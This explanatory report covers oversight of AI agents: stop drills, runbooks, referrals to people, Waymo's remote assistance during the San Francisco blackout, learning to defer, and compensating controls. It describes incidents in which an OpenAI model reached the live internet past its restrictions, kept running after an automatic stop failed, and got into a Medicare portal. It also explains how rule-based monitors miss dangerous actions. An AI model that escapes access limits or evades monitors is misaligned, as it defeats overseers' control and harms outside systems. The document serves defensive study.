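- A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later.
- The automatic stop failed to act.
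- The run continued for about another two and a half hours, until staff stopped it by hand.

NDTV Profit counts the two and a half hours from the alert rather than the acknowledgement, a difference of three minutes. The accounts agree on everything relevant here, but they all rely on OpenAI's own disclosures.

If this was a highest-priority alert, the August rule required a pause within 30 minutes unless staff could show that the alert was false. The alert was real, so in that case the run went on for about two hours too long. An acknowledgement shows only that someone has seen an alert, and the person who acknowledged this one may have expected the run to stop automatically, which would be a natural mistake.

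According to OpenAI's statement, as quoted by NDTV Profit, the company's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and although the second was true, it helped little because detection reduces harm only if a stop follows. A safety case that relies on monitoring should therefore include the stop as a separate assumption, with an owner and a check in the assumption register.

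OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run and plans to train the model afresh. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to look for weaknesses). Outsiders could in principle check whether it had met these conditions. According to Tom's Hardware, a spokesperson also told Axios that training would resume only when the company was "confident" in additional safeguards, which is much harder to check.

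The coding agent's owner can learn whether her own stop works only by using it. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then verifies that it has lost access to its systems and is no longer doing anything, rather than relying on the agent's reply that it has stopped. The commentary recommends that organisations that use agents in teams also run the drill with teams, which is sensible after an attack that involved about 700 agents.

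A good drill for the coding agent would interrupt it in each phase of a migration in staging, including the middle of a switch. Carlucci and colleagues point out that programs an agent started can keep running after the agent ends, so the engineer should look for those too. In some drills, she should disable the automatic stop without telling her colleagues and time how long they take to notice. OpenAI faced this situation in September, and testing only whether the automatic stop works would not prepare anyone for it.

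Drills also have to be frequent to show that the stop is reliable. After ten successful drills in a row, the 95% upper bound on the stop's failure rate is still 26%, and it takes 59 to lower it to 5%. A nightly automated drill in staging would reach that number in two months. NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 that include checking that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

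### A runbook for the fourth hour

Suppose the migration starts at 10 p.m. and reaches the four-hour limit at 2 a.m. The agent deletes nothing from the old database, and a separate program keeps copying new orders back to it. The engineer has a tested script that returns customers to the old copy of any table. Doing this for every table takes up to 90 minutes, and traffic starts to rise at 8 a.m.

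| Part | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The job has run for four hours and tables remain to be moved. A warning comes at three hours and 25 minutes. |
| Immediate action | At the warning, a program keeps the agent from starting another table. At four hours, the agent's credentials expire. By one minute past, the on-call engineer confirms that neither database has an open connection from the agent or from any program it started. If one does, she disconnects the agent's machine. |
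| Fallback | If the agent was between tables, leave everything as it is. If it was copying a table, discard the partial copy. If it was switching customers over, run the return script for that table. If the phase is unclear, run the script for every table. |
| Who decides | The head of the database team, or the platform manager if she does not answer within ten minutes. The engineer may return more tables without asking but may not restart the agent. |
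| Time allowed | Until six in the morning. |
| If no decision comes | The agent stays off. At six, the engineer returns every table to the old database. |
| Evidence to keep | The agent's log, its model version and permissions, the number of records in each copy of each table, and the time of every step. Save all of this before anyone restarts anything. |
| Conditions for closing | The record counts match, and a sample of records checked by hand is correct. No locks or queued changes remain. The stop has worked again in a drill. The head of the team has written down how the remaining tables will move. |

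The six o'clock deadline leaves time for the fallback. If the script needs 90 minutes, a return that begins at six will finish at half past seven, half an hour before traffic rises. The engineer checks for open connections herself because the automatic expiry of the credentials could fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did. Disconnecting the machine gives her a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the credentials.

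Only the trigger and the warning are specific to the fourth hour. If the owner replaces them with a failed check, or with five minutes of searching without finding an entry that fits, most of the other instructions can serve as her rule for unlisted cases. The immediate action would need one change, because the credentials would still be valid and the engineer would have to revoke them herself after moving the agent to its fallback state. She may also need permission to depart from this rule in an emergency it does not fit.

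A company that expects the migration to take 12 hours would have to use this runbook on the first night. That suggests a fault in the plan, since a procedure for exceptions should not be part of the schedule. The owner could divide the migration into four jobs of about three hours each and run one a night. The tests would then cover the length of each job, but still not the live data or the agent's permission to change it. The engineer would need the fourth-hour runbook only if a job overran.

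## Referring unresolved cases to people

A referral passes a case that the system or its operator cannot settle to someone with the authority and knowledge to decide it. The on-call engineer makes a referral when she reaches the four-hour limit and phones the head of the database team. An AI system can also make one. For example, the coding agent might find that two tables give different addresses for the same customers and ask the database team which table to trust.

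After a referral, the system usually still does the work, but it follows the person's answer. Referrals are easy to confuse with alerts, approvals and handovers of control. An alert only reports that something has happened, and acknowledging it decides nothing, as in OpenAI's failed stop of 20 September. An approval is a yes or no to an action the system has already chosen, and the person giving it may never learn what the alternatives were. In a handover of control, the person takes over the work itself, as a driver does when a level 3 car issues a request to intervene.

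### What a referral should contain

The person who receives a referral may have just woken up or may have ten others waiting, so the message should contain the information they need to make a decision. At a minimum, it should include the question, the options, the deadline, and what the system will do while it waits.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | The orders table and the billing table give different addresses for 1,240 customers. Which should the new database use? |
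| Options | The orders table; the billing table; both, with a mark for later review; or don't know, in which case the agent leaves both tables where they are |
| Deadline | Six in the morning |
| Meanwhile | The agent moves only tables without addresses, and customers keep using the old database. If nobody answers by six, the agent treats the answer as "don't know". |

The "don't know" option gives a tired person an alternative to guessing. The deadline depends on how long the waiting state stays safe, as it does in a runbook. Designers are most likely to neglect the last row, because they expect quick answers. What the system does while it waits hardly matters if answers usually arrive in ten seconds, but Waymo discovered that it becomes very important if they start to take half an hour.

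### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo runs robotaxis without drivers in several American cities. When the driving software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a request to a remote assistant. According to Waymo's *Advice not control*, the assistants answer specific requests rather than monitoring cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a separate team in the United States, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped vehicle.

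When a remote assistant moves a robotaxi, the car has handed over control, whereas asking the assistant a question is closer to a referral. The referral is incomplete because the car may reject the answer, so the assistant does not fully have the authority to decide. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks such distinctions miss the point. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant must be acceptably safe in combination. This is the right standard for any system that refers cases, because testing the system alone does not show what happens when the person's answer is late or wrong.

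### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

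Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. These cars had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car ended up driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The filing counts stops, about two per car, whereas KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo also says that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers.

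According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, answers slowed, and some cars stopped at intersections to wait for a response. The sun sets just before five in San Francisco in late December, so darkness may have contributed, though Waymo does not give it as a cause. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended service and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots.

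The city's records show earlier trouble. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car out of the way. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

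A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when help would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. At another fire, a Waymo car blocked a street even though the city had already messaged robotaxi companies twice to avoid the area.

The city identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it says the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The true number was probably higher, because city staff had more urgent things to do than record incidents. The hotline had already failed six months earlier, in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls over 38 minutes during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

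Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many robotaxis at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He is probably right, since Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend service after the surge began. But an earlier suspension would have solved only part of the problem, because cars still have to cross dark intersections on their way to a depot. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service.

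The cars also needed a better place to wait. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that several design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot communicate with an assistant in time. During the blackout, many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road instead. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, writes that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, is arguably level 3 automation rather than level 4.

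### How the queue grows

If 20 remote assistants each take one minute to answer a request, they can answer 20 requests a minute. These numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's. If 30 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute and reaches 600 after an hour. The assistants need 30 minutes to clear that backlog, so a car that asks then will wait 30 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give.

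The delay also continues after the surge ends. If arrivals drop to 10 a minute after the first hour, the backlog shrinks by 10 a minute and takes another hour to clear.

A company might have hired those 20 assistants after a careful study of demand. Suppose it has 2,000 cars and each asks for help once every 200 minutes on average, for a total of 10 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, the number of requests exceeds 20 in only about one minute in 630. Twenty assistants therefore seem like more than enough, and they are idle half of the time.

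In a blackout, the cars' requests are no longer independent. If 400 cars are in the affected area and each sends a request about a dark signal every 20 minutes, they add 20 requests a minute, raising the total to 30. The study of demand was accurate for ordinary days but does not apply when one event gives hundreds of cars the same reason to send a request. Most months of the company's data would contain no such event.

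Stalled cars can make this worse by blocking other cars, which then send their own requests for help. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco. He suggests that some companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. He says he is speculating about Waymo, however.

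Waymo's published figures give his suggestion some support. According to The Star, the company said in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time. KQED reports instead that Waymo employs 70 in total, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If 70 had been on duty during the blackout and each answer had taken a minute, they could have handled one request for each of the 7,000 crossings in 100 minutes. Perhaps fewer people were available, each case took much longer, or cars sent repeated requests. Outsiders cannot tell, because all seven companies in Markey's investigation refused to disclose how often their cars need assistance. To judge whether a company can cope with a blackout, a regulator needs that rate, the average time per answer, and an estimate of how both change when many cars have the same problem.

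Answering the most urgent requests first would help even without more staff. In the example, if assistants answer requests in order of arrival, a car that starts blocking an ambulance an hour in waits 30 minutes, like any other car. If urgent requests go first, it waits about a minute. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since introduced a form of triage. Triage does not let staff answer more requests, so less urgent cars wait slightly longer. That is acceptable if they are parked at the curb, but not if they are standing in an intersection.

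### One decision for many cases

Most of the requests from the cars in San Francisco raised the same question, and the answer was usually to proceed, so someone could have answered once for all of them. In the example, suppose a manager notices the pattern and after ten minutes instructs every car in the area to treat dark signals as four-way stops without sending a request. The backlog at that point is 100 requests and the longest wait is five minutes. New requests then fall to their usual 10 a minute, and the instruction also resolves most of the requests already waiting.

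*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, who told a city hearing in March that the company can now inform its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights do not need to contact remote assistance. According to Waymo's filing, this relies on an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a system for marking a region as blacked out. KQED reports that Waymo has also improved its staffing for major incidents but would not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

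A decision for a whole class of cases depends on how well the class is defined. Waymo says police officers had to direct traffic at some intersections during the blackout, and a car that follows the four-way rule there may fail to obey an officer's signal. This risk is realistic, since Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. The instruction to the fleet should therefore exclude intersections where a person is directing traffic, and cars that reach one should still request a human decision.

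A wrong instruction to the fleet could also misdirect 829 cars, whereas an assistant's wrong answer to a single request affects only one. Someone more senior than the person who answers individual requests should therefore decide on fleet-wide instructions. Each instruction should cover a stated area and expire after a stated time, and staff should check the first few cars that follow it.

The approach also depends on recognising the class in time. An operator can count requests by question and place, and call a manager if, for example, 20 cars in one district send the same request within five minutes. A surge in referrals may be a reason to reduce the service as well as to answer faster. Waymo's fixes are specific to dark signals, but other events can also affect many cars at once. In November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco and several Waymo cars stalled in traffic, according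 to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

The coding agent's owner can handle the 1,240 conflicting addresses the same way. If the agent asked about each customer separately, an engineer who needed a minute per answer would spend more than 20 hours on them. Answering one question about the two tables would take her a few minutes. She should first check perhaps 30 of the records to make sure the conflicts have the same cause, since some customers may deliberately use different addresses for deliveries and bills.

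### When outsiders need an answer

The dispatchers in San Francisco also needed to refer a case, to someone at Waymo with the authority to move a car, but they could not get through. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that the mayor also had difficulty when he contacted the company directly, and that Waymo suspended its service after he wrote to its co-chief executive demanding that it do so.

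Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires companies with driverless cars to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the situation of all the company's vehicles on public roads and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or have it move as the official directs. When officials tell a company to keep out of an emergency area, it has two minutes to instruct its fleet. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the regulations that implement these duties, along with standards for remote staff. The department can now also restrict the size of a company's fleet.

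The law rightly requires the person who answers the call to have the power to act. Otherwise, a company could comply by hiring people who can only answer the phone and apologise. But the 30-second limit applies only to answering. The law sets no time limit for moving the car, which was what mattered in the ambulance case. According to GSMinfo, Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, says it takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve a problem with a Waymo car.

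The 30-second rule will also be hardest to meet in the emergencies it is meant for, because a blackout or an earthquake increases both calls from officials and requests from cars. Assigning separate staff to each would keep one queue from delaying the other. The city wants regulators to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans in exercises. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings and Koopman likewise said that companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size.

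### Choosing which cases to refer

Waymo's cars referred too many easy cases on 20 December. Machine learning researchers have studied how a system should choose which cases to refer, first under the name of selective prediction. A selective system can answer a case or decline it. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Declining more of the doubtful cases usually lowers the error rate but leaves more work for people.

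C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under his rule, as in the test for whether to stop a job, the system should decline when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of declining. If a mistake by the coding agent costs $1,000 and a referral costs $20 of an engineer's time, the agent should refer any case it has more than a 2% chance of getting wrong.

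The rule can also include waiting time. If each minute of waiting costs $10, a 30-minute queue raises the cost of a referral to $320, so the agent should refer only cases in which its chance of being wrong is above 32%. A fixed threshold is therefore wrong either on quiet days or during a surge. For some mistakes, such as hitting a pedestrian, a 32% risk is unacceptable however long the queue is, and the system should go to a safe state and wait.

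*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed with 99.9% confidence an error rate of at most 2%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses. The model had to decline a little over 40% of the images to achieve this.

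The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as those used to set the threshold, which is not the case when a system operates outside the conditions it was evaluated for. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested a question-answering model on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. When the model's own probabilities determined which questions it answered, it could answer 48% of them at 80% accuracy. The researchers also trained a separate program to predict the model's errors, using some unfamiliar questions of another kind, and this raised the share to 56%. This modest improvement suggests that a system's own probabilities are a weak guide to which cases it should refer to people.

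Selective prediction also takes no account of the person who receives the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced learning to defer, which trains a system to factor in how accurate that person is on each kind of case. If all mistakes are equally serious and referral itself has no downside, the system should defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than it is. The invented probabilities below show how the two methods differ.

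| Kind of case | Agent is right | Engineer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Illegible date | 70% | 60% |
| Unusual discount | 90% | 99% |

A selective agent that refers every case it is less than 80% sure of would send the engineer the illegible dates and keep the discounts. If the two kinds of case are equally common, 75% of the results would be right. An agent that has learned to defer would send the discounts and keep the dates, and 84.5% of the results would be right. It keeps the cases it is less sure of because the engineer is even worse at them.

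*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method for training a model's predictions and deferrals together that approaches the best possible combination as the amount of data grows. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) applies a related method to medical images. On past mammograms from British screening, the method produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two clinicians, with no more missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Because these results come from past images, they do not show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases a machine had chosen for them.

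Most of this research assumes that a person is always available. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues instead limited the number of cases each reviewer could receive. In simulated fraud detection with simulated reviewers, their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler approaches. However, a limit based on normal days would not have prepared anyone for the blackout.

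### Whether the person knows better

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, states that the car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

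In this case the referral made things worse, because the car had already stopped correctly. All seven companies in Markey's investigation claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. Markey criticises Waymo for employing half of its assistants abroad, where they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. That may be a fair concern about knowledge of the rules, but this assistant worked in Michigan. It is still unknown why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The assistant may have misread the picture or seen an outdated one. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it did not ask whether the car should remain stopped.

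People also tend to accept a machine's output too readily, which is called automation bias. They may follow bad advice or overlook a problem that the machine did not report. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simplified flying task. Those with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed more events than those with no aid, because they did not notice events that the aid failed to report. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

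Experts are misled by wrong suggestions less often than novices, but they are still misled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from about 82% to about 46%. A reviewer who performs this badly on the system's mistakes is a weak safeguard against them, though the radiologists in this study were not told which suggestions were doubtful.

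What a referral tells a person affects how well they decide. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked people to classify wildlife photographs that an AI system had passed on to them. People did best when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its answer. The coding agent's referral should therefore describe the conflict between the two tables without recommending one, at least until the engineer has formed a view.

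All of these experiments used tasks that people had trained for or could learn quickly. Cases outside the tested conditions are often new to the reviewer too. Learning to defer requires a record of how often the person has been right on similar cases, and a new kind of case has no such record. The head of the database team knows her tables well enough to judge which addresses are correct, but she may know no better than the agent whether it can safely work for another eight hours, because nobody has seen it run that long.

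An owner can test her reviewers the same way as a detector, by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. She could also send important cases to two people who answer separately. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. But their mistakes are not independent when both see the same misleading picture, which happens often. Double review also halves the number of cases the staff can handle. When nobody has relevant experience, the sensible answer is usually "don't know", and the system should stay in its safe state until someone has gathered evidence.

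### Telling people outside the organisation

Sometimes the people with the authority and knowledge to decide work for another organisation. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September.

OpenAI could investigate what its agent had done, but only the portal's operators could examine their own records, close the gap or decide whether to warn patients. They could do none of this until they knew about the access. Organisations in this position often do not find out by themselves, as Anthropic learned from the two victims it reached.

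It is unclear from the two dates how much of the delay came before OpenAI recognised what had happened. If most of it did, the remedy is better detection, but if OpenAI knew for weeks, it is a deadline for telling the people affected. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify its regulator after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data it is responsible for. That rule was not written for a company whose software enters someone else's system, but it shows how quickly lawmakers think such a message can be sent.

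Evidence can also be deleted during a delay. If a portal kept its access records for 90 days, a notice that took 84 days would have left its operators six days to examine them. The deadline should therefore start when someone first has good reason to suspect that the agent reached an outside system, and the first message can be incomplete. Like any referral, it needs to cover what the sender knows and does not know, what the recipient could do and how soon, and whether the agent is still running.

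The coding agent's runbook should name the person who sends this message and list contacts for every outside system the agent might reach, including one at the company that hosts the new database. A general support address is not enough, because the message may sit in a queue there. The owner should call each contact once before the migration to check that someone answers and can act on a problem.

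## Compensating controls and how much risk they offset

If the head of the database team decides that the migration has to go ahead even though no test covers it, she needs compensating controls to make up for the missing evidence. Organisations that must meet long lists of security requirements also use these controls for systems that cannot meet every item.

### Definitions from payment cards and government computing

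Companies that handle payment card data have to meet security requirements set by the card industry. PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) lets a company use a compensating control if a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. The usual case is an old system that nobody can update, according to PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*. The substitute must:

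- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement
- provide a similar level of defence
- go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements
- address the additional risk of not meeting the original requirement
- work now and in the future, since it cannot make up for a task that the company failed to do in the past

SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI* reproduces an older wording of the fourth test, which requires the control to be "commensurate with" the additional risk, so a larger gap needs a stronger control.

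In the standard's example of an inadequate substitute, a company sends administrators' passwords over its network unencrypted and tries to compensate by requiring complex passwords and locking out anyone who guesses wrong too often. Neither measure stops an eavesdropper from reading a password, and the standard already requires both. In its example of an acceptable substitute, a supplier has not yet released a security update for a vulnerable network connection, so the company separates that part of its network from the rest, lets only the devices that need the connection use it, and monitors all traffic to it. The first two measures limit what an attacker can reach, and only the monitoring depends on recognising an attack.

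The company records each substitute on a worksheet, along with the constraint, the added risk, how it tested the substitute and how it will maintain it. An assessor reviews every substitute each year. According to the standard, a control that works in one environment may not work in another.

*Compensating controls*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines them as controls that replace those in NIST's standard sets and provide "equivalent or comparable protection". NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* adds that an organisation must explain why it could not use the original control and how the substitute meets the same need. The organisation must then assess and accept the risk of using the substitute. One missing control may need several substitutes, and some may be temporary.

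An older definition, NIST's *compensating security control*, includes management and operational measures as well as technical ones. One of NIST's examples is a small organisation that has too few staff to divide sensitive duties, so it audits their work more often. More frequent audits are reasonable for an office with one bookkeeper but less so for a coding agent that changes 500 records a minute, because the agent could get 30,000 records wrong between hourly audits.

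### When the missing item is an evaluation

An evaluation does not prevent harm by itself, although both definitions assume that the missing item is a safeguard. If a test reveals that the agent ruins tables, the test prevents harm only when the owner fixes the agent or decides not to use it. An evaluation is meant to support the claim that risk is below a limit, so a substitute has the same intent if it supports that claim in another way.

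The expected loss per task is p × H, where p is the probability of a failure and H is the harm it causes. Evaluations provide evidence about p. Many compensating controls reduce H rather than p, so the owner doesn't need to know p as precisely.

Suppose the owner accepts an expected loss of at most $10 per task, where each task is one table. If a ruined table costs $50,000 in lost orders, the agent may ruin no more than one table in 5,000. To show that with 95% confidence, she would need about 15,000 tests without a failure. Now suppose she lets the agent write only to a new copy that no customer uses, and an engineer finds and discards the bad copies. A failure then costs $100 of the engineer's time, as it did in staging, so the agent may fail on up to one table in ten, and she needs only 29 tests without a failure to show that with the same confidence.

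If she has 300 clean tests from staging, they support an upper bound of 1% on the agent's failure rate there. The tests do not cover live data, but the failure rate on live data could be ten times that bound without exceeding her limit. The restriction lets her rely on a much weaker claim about the agent's reliability, though it provides no evidence that the agent is reliable.

The payment card tests apply fairly well to AI systems. To match the rigour of an evaluation, the owner has to test the substitute control too, for example by trying to alter the old database with the agent's own credentials. To show comparable protection, she needs to estimate how much harm the control prevents, and a manager's promise to watch the agent more closely doesn't provide that estimate.

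Compensating controls must go above and beyond the safeguards the company was already relying on. The migration plan already includes a recent backup, an on-call engineer and no internet access, so none of these counts as a compensating control. The same rule applies to many common safeguards. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that organisations give AI models only the privileges they need, admit only authorised users, and limit models' access to internal services. A company that already does this for every system must restrict an untested system further.

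The owner can make the substitute proportionate by matching a control to each value that changed in the condition vector. Limiting jobs to three hours, for example, addresses only the length of the task. She should also count any risk that the substitute adds. More jobs mean more starts and stops, and each one could leave a table locked.

Restricting an agent doesn't reduce the risk from work it has already done. If it has worked on live data for a month without being tested, someone still has to check that month's records, even if a restriction starts today.

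Companies are most likely to fail the requirement that they have a valid constraint. In their slides, *All About INFI*, Matt O'Connor and John Bloomfield of the PCI council state that poor planning is not a valid reason for a compensating control, and that convenience for the sake of pleasing customers is not a constraint. By this standard, a company that skipped an evaluation to meet a launch date does not qualify, whereas one that cannot reproduce real customer traffic in staging probably does. The company that skipped its evaluation should still add controls, because they reduce the risk whatever the reason for the gap. It should also record that it chose to accept a risk, because it could have done the tests.

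### The main measures

These are the measures that owners of AI systems most often have available.

| Measure | Kind | What it offsets | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | Engineering | Harm to data and systems that the task does not need | The remaining permissions are enough to do harm, or another account is within the agent's reach |
| Shorter sessions | Engineering if access expires by itself, administrative if a person must end the session | Mistakes that build up over a long task | Each session inherits the mistakes of the previous one |
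| Fewer copies | Engineering if the platform refuses extra copies, otherwise administrative | Many copies making the same mistake, or interfering with each other | One copy does as much work by running faster or starting helper programs |
| Reversible actions only | Engineering | Permanent loss | Nobody has tested the reversal, or people act on wrong data before it happens |
| A second approver | Administrative | Bad actions that one person would allow | Each approver relies on the other |
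| Extra review | Administrative | Mistakes in finished work | Reviewers have too much to read or accept what the system tells them |
| Restricted users | Administrative | Unfamiliar requests and deliberate misuse | People share accounts, or the unfamiliar material arrives in the data |
| Added staffing | Administrative | Slow responses to alerts and referrals | The additional staff lack knowledge or authority, or all become busy at once |

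Established safety practice prefers engineering controls because they depend less on human effort, but even these controls, such as shorter sessions, need care. Each of the owner's tests started from a clean copy of the data, but the second three-hour session of the migration starts from whatever the first one left. If the agent also reads its own notes from the first session, a misunderstanding can last all night even though no session exceeds four hours. The owner can reduce this risk by having a program check the data between sessions and by giving each session fresh instructions.

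Running fewer copies gives people time to notice a mistake before the agent repeats it many times. Suppose each copy finishes a table every 15 minutes, every table contains a date format that the agent misreads, and staff take an hour to notice. Forty copies would ruin 160 tables in that hour, and one copy would ruin four. If failures were unrelated from one table to the next, running one copy would only spread the same number of failures over a longer time.

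Actions are often less reversible than they look. An engineer can restore a deleted record from a backup, but can't retract an email that someone has read or undo the disclosure of a customer's address. Even a reversible action can cause harm before anyone reverses it. If the agent enters a wrong price at noon and the company can't restore the old one until six, customers have six hours to place orders at the wrong price.

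A second approver is most useful when they have different information from the first. For the migration, one person could check the agent's plan and another could check the resulting data. Restricting users to five database engineers would keep out strange requests, but the agent could still read an instruction typed into a customer record years ago. Adding an engineer shortens the time during which a mistake does damage, but only if that engineer is allowed to stop the agent, and it does not make mistakes less likely.

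### Limits and detectors

Some of these measures make an action impossible. An agent without permission to change the billing database cannot change it, whether it is working well, has misunderstood its instructions or is following an instruction hidden in the data, so the owner does not need to predict which of these will happen. Other measures allow an action unless a monitor, approver or reviewer recognises that something is wrong. Their value depends on how often they catch problems, and that rate has usually been measured under the old conditions.

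Detectors have a serious weakness when a system runs outside the conditions it was tested in. The owner needs a detector because she does not know what mistakes the system will make there, but for the same reason she does not know whether the detector will catch them. The change in conditions can make the system less reliable and the detector less sensitive at the same time.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how large this effect can be by testing safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they take effect. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. On two collections of actions that developers had used to tune or patch the rules, it missed about 6% of the actions it should have blocked. On a third collection, mostly about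 cloud services and software infrastructure that the rules did not target, it missed 46 of 87, or 53%. No attacker was trying to avoid the rules, so the change of subject was enough to raise the miss rate.

The rules can stop only the actions they are written to detect, though they are easy to mistake for a limit because they run automatically and consistently. For the coding agent, a rule that blocks commands containing the word "delete" is a detector, because it misses other ways to remove a record. A database account without permission to remove records is a limit, because it prevents removal whatever command the agent uses.

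Limits can also fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got past a restriction on its outside access after about an hour of trying. The restriction had seemed adequate partly because earlier models gave up when they met it, but a more persistent model could not be relied on to do the same.

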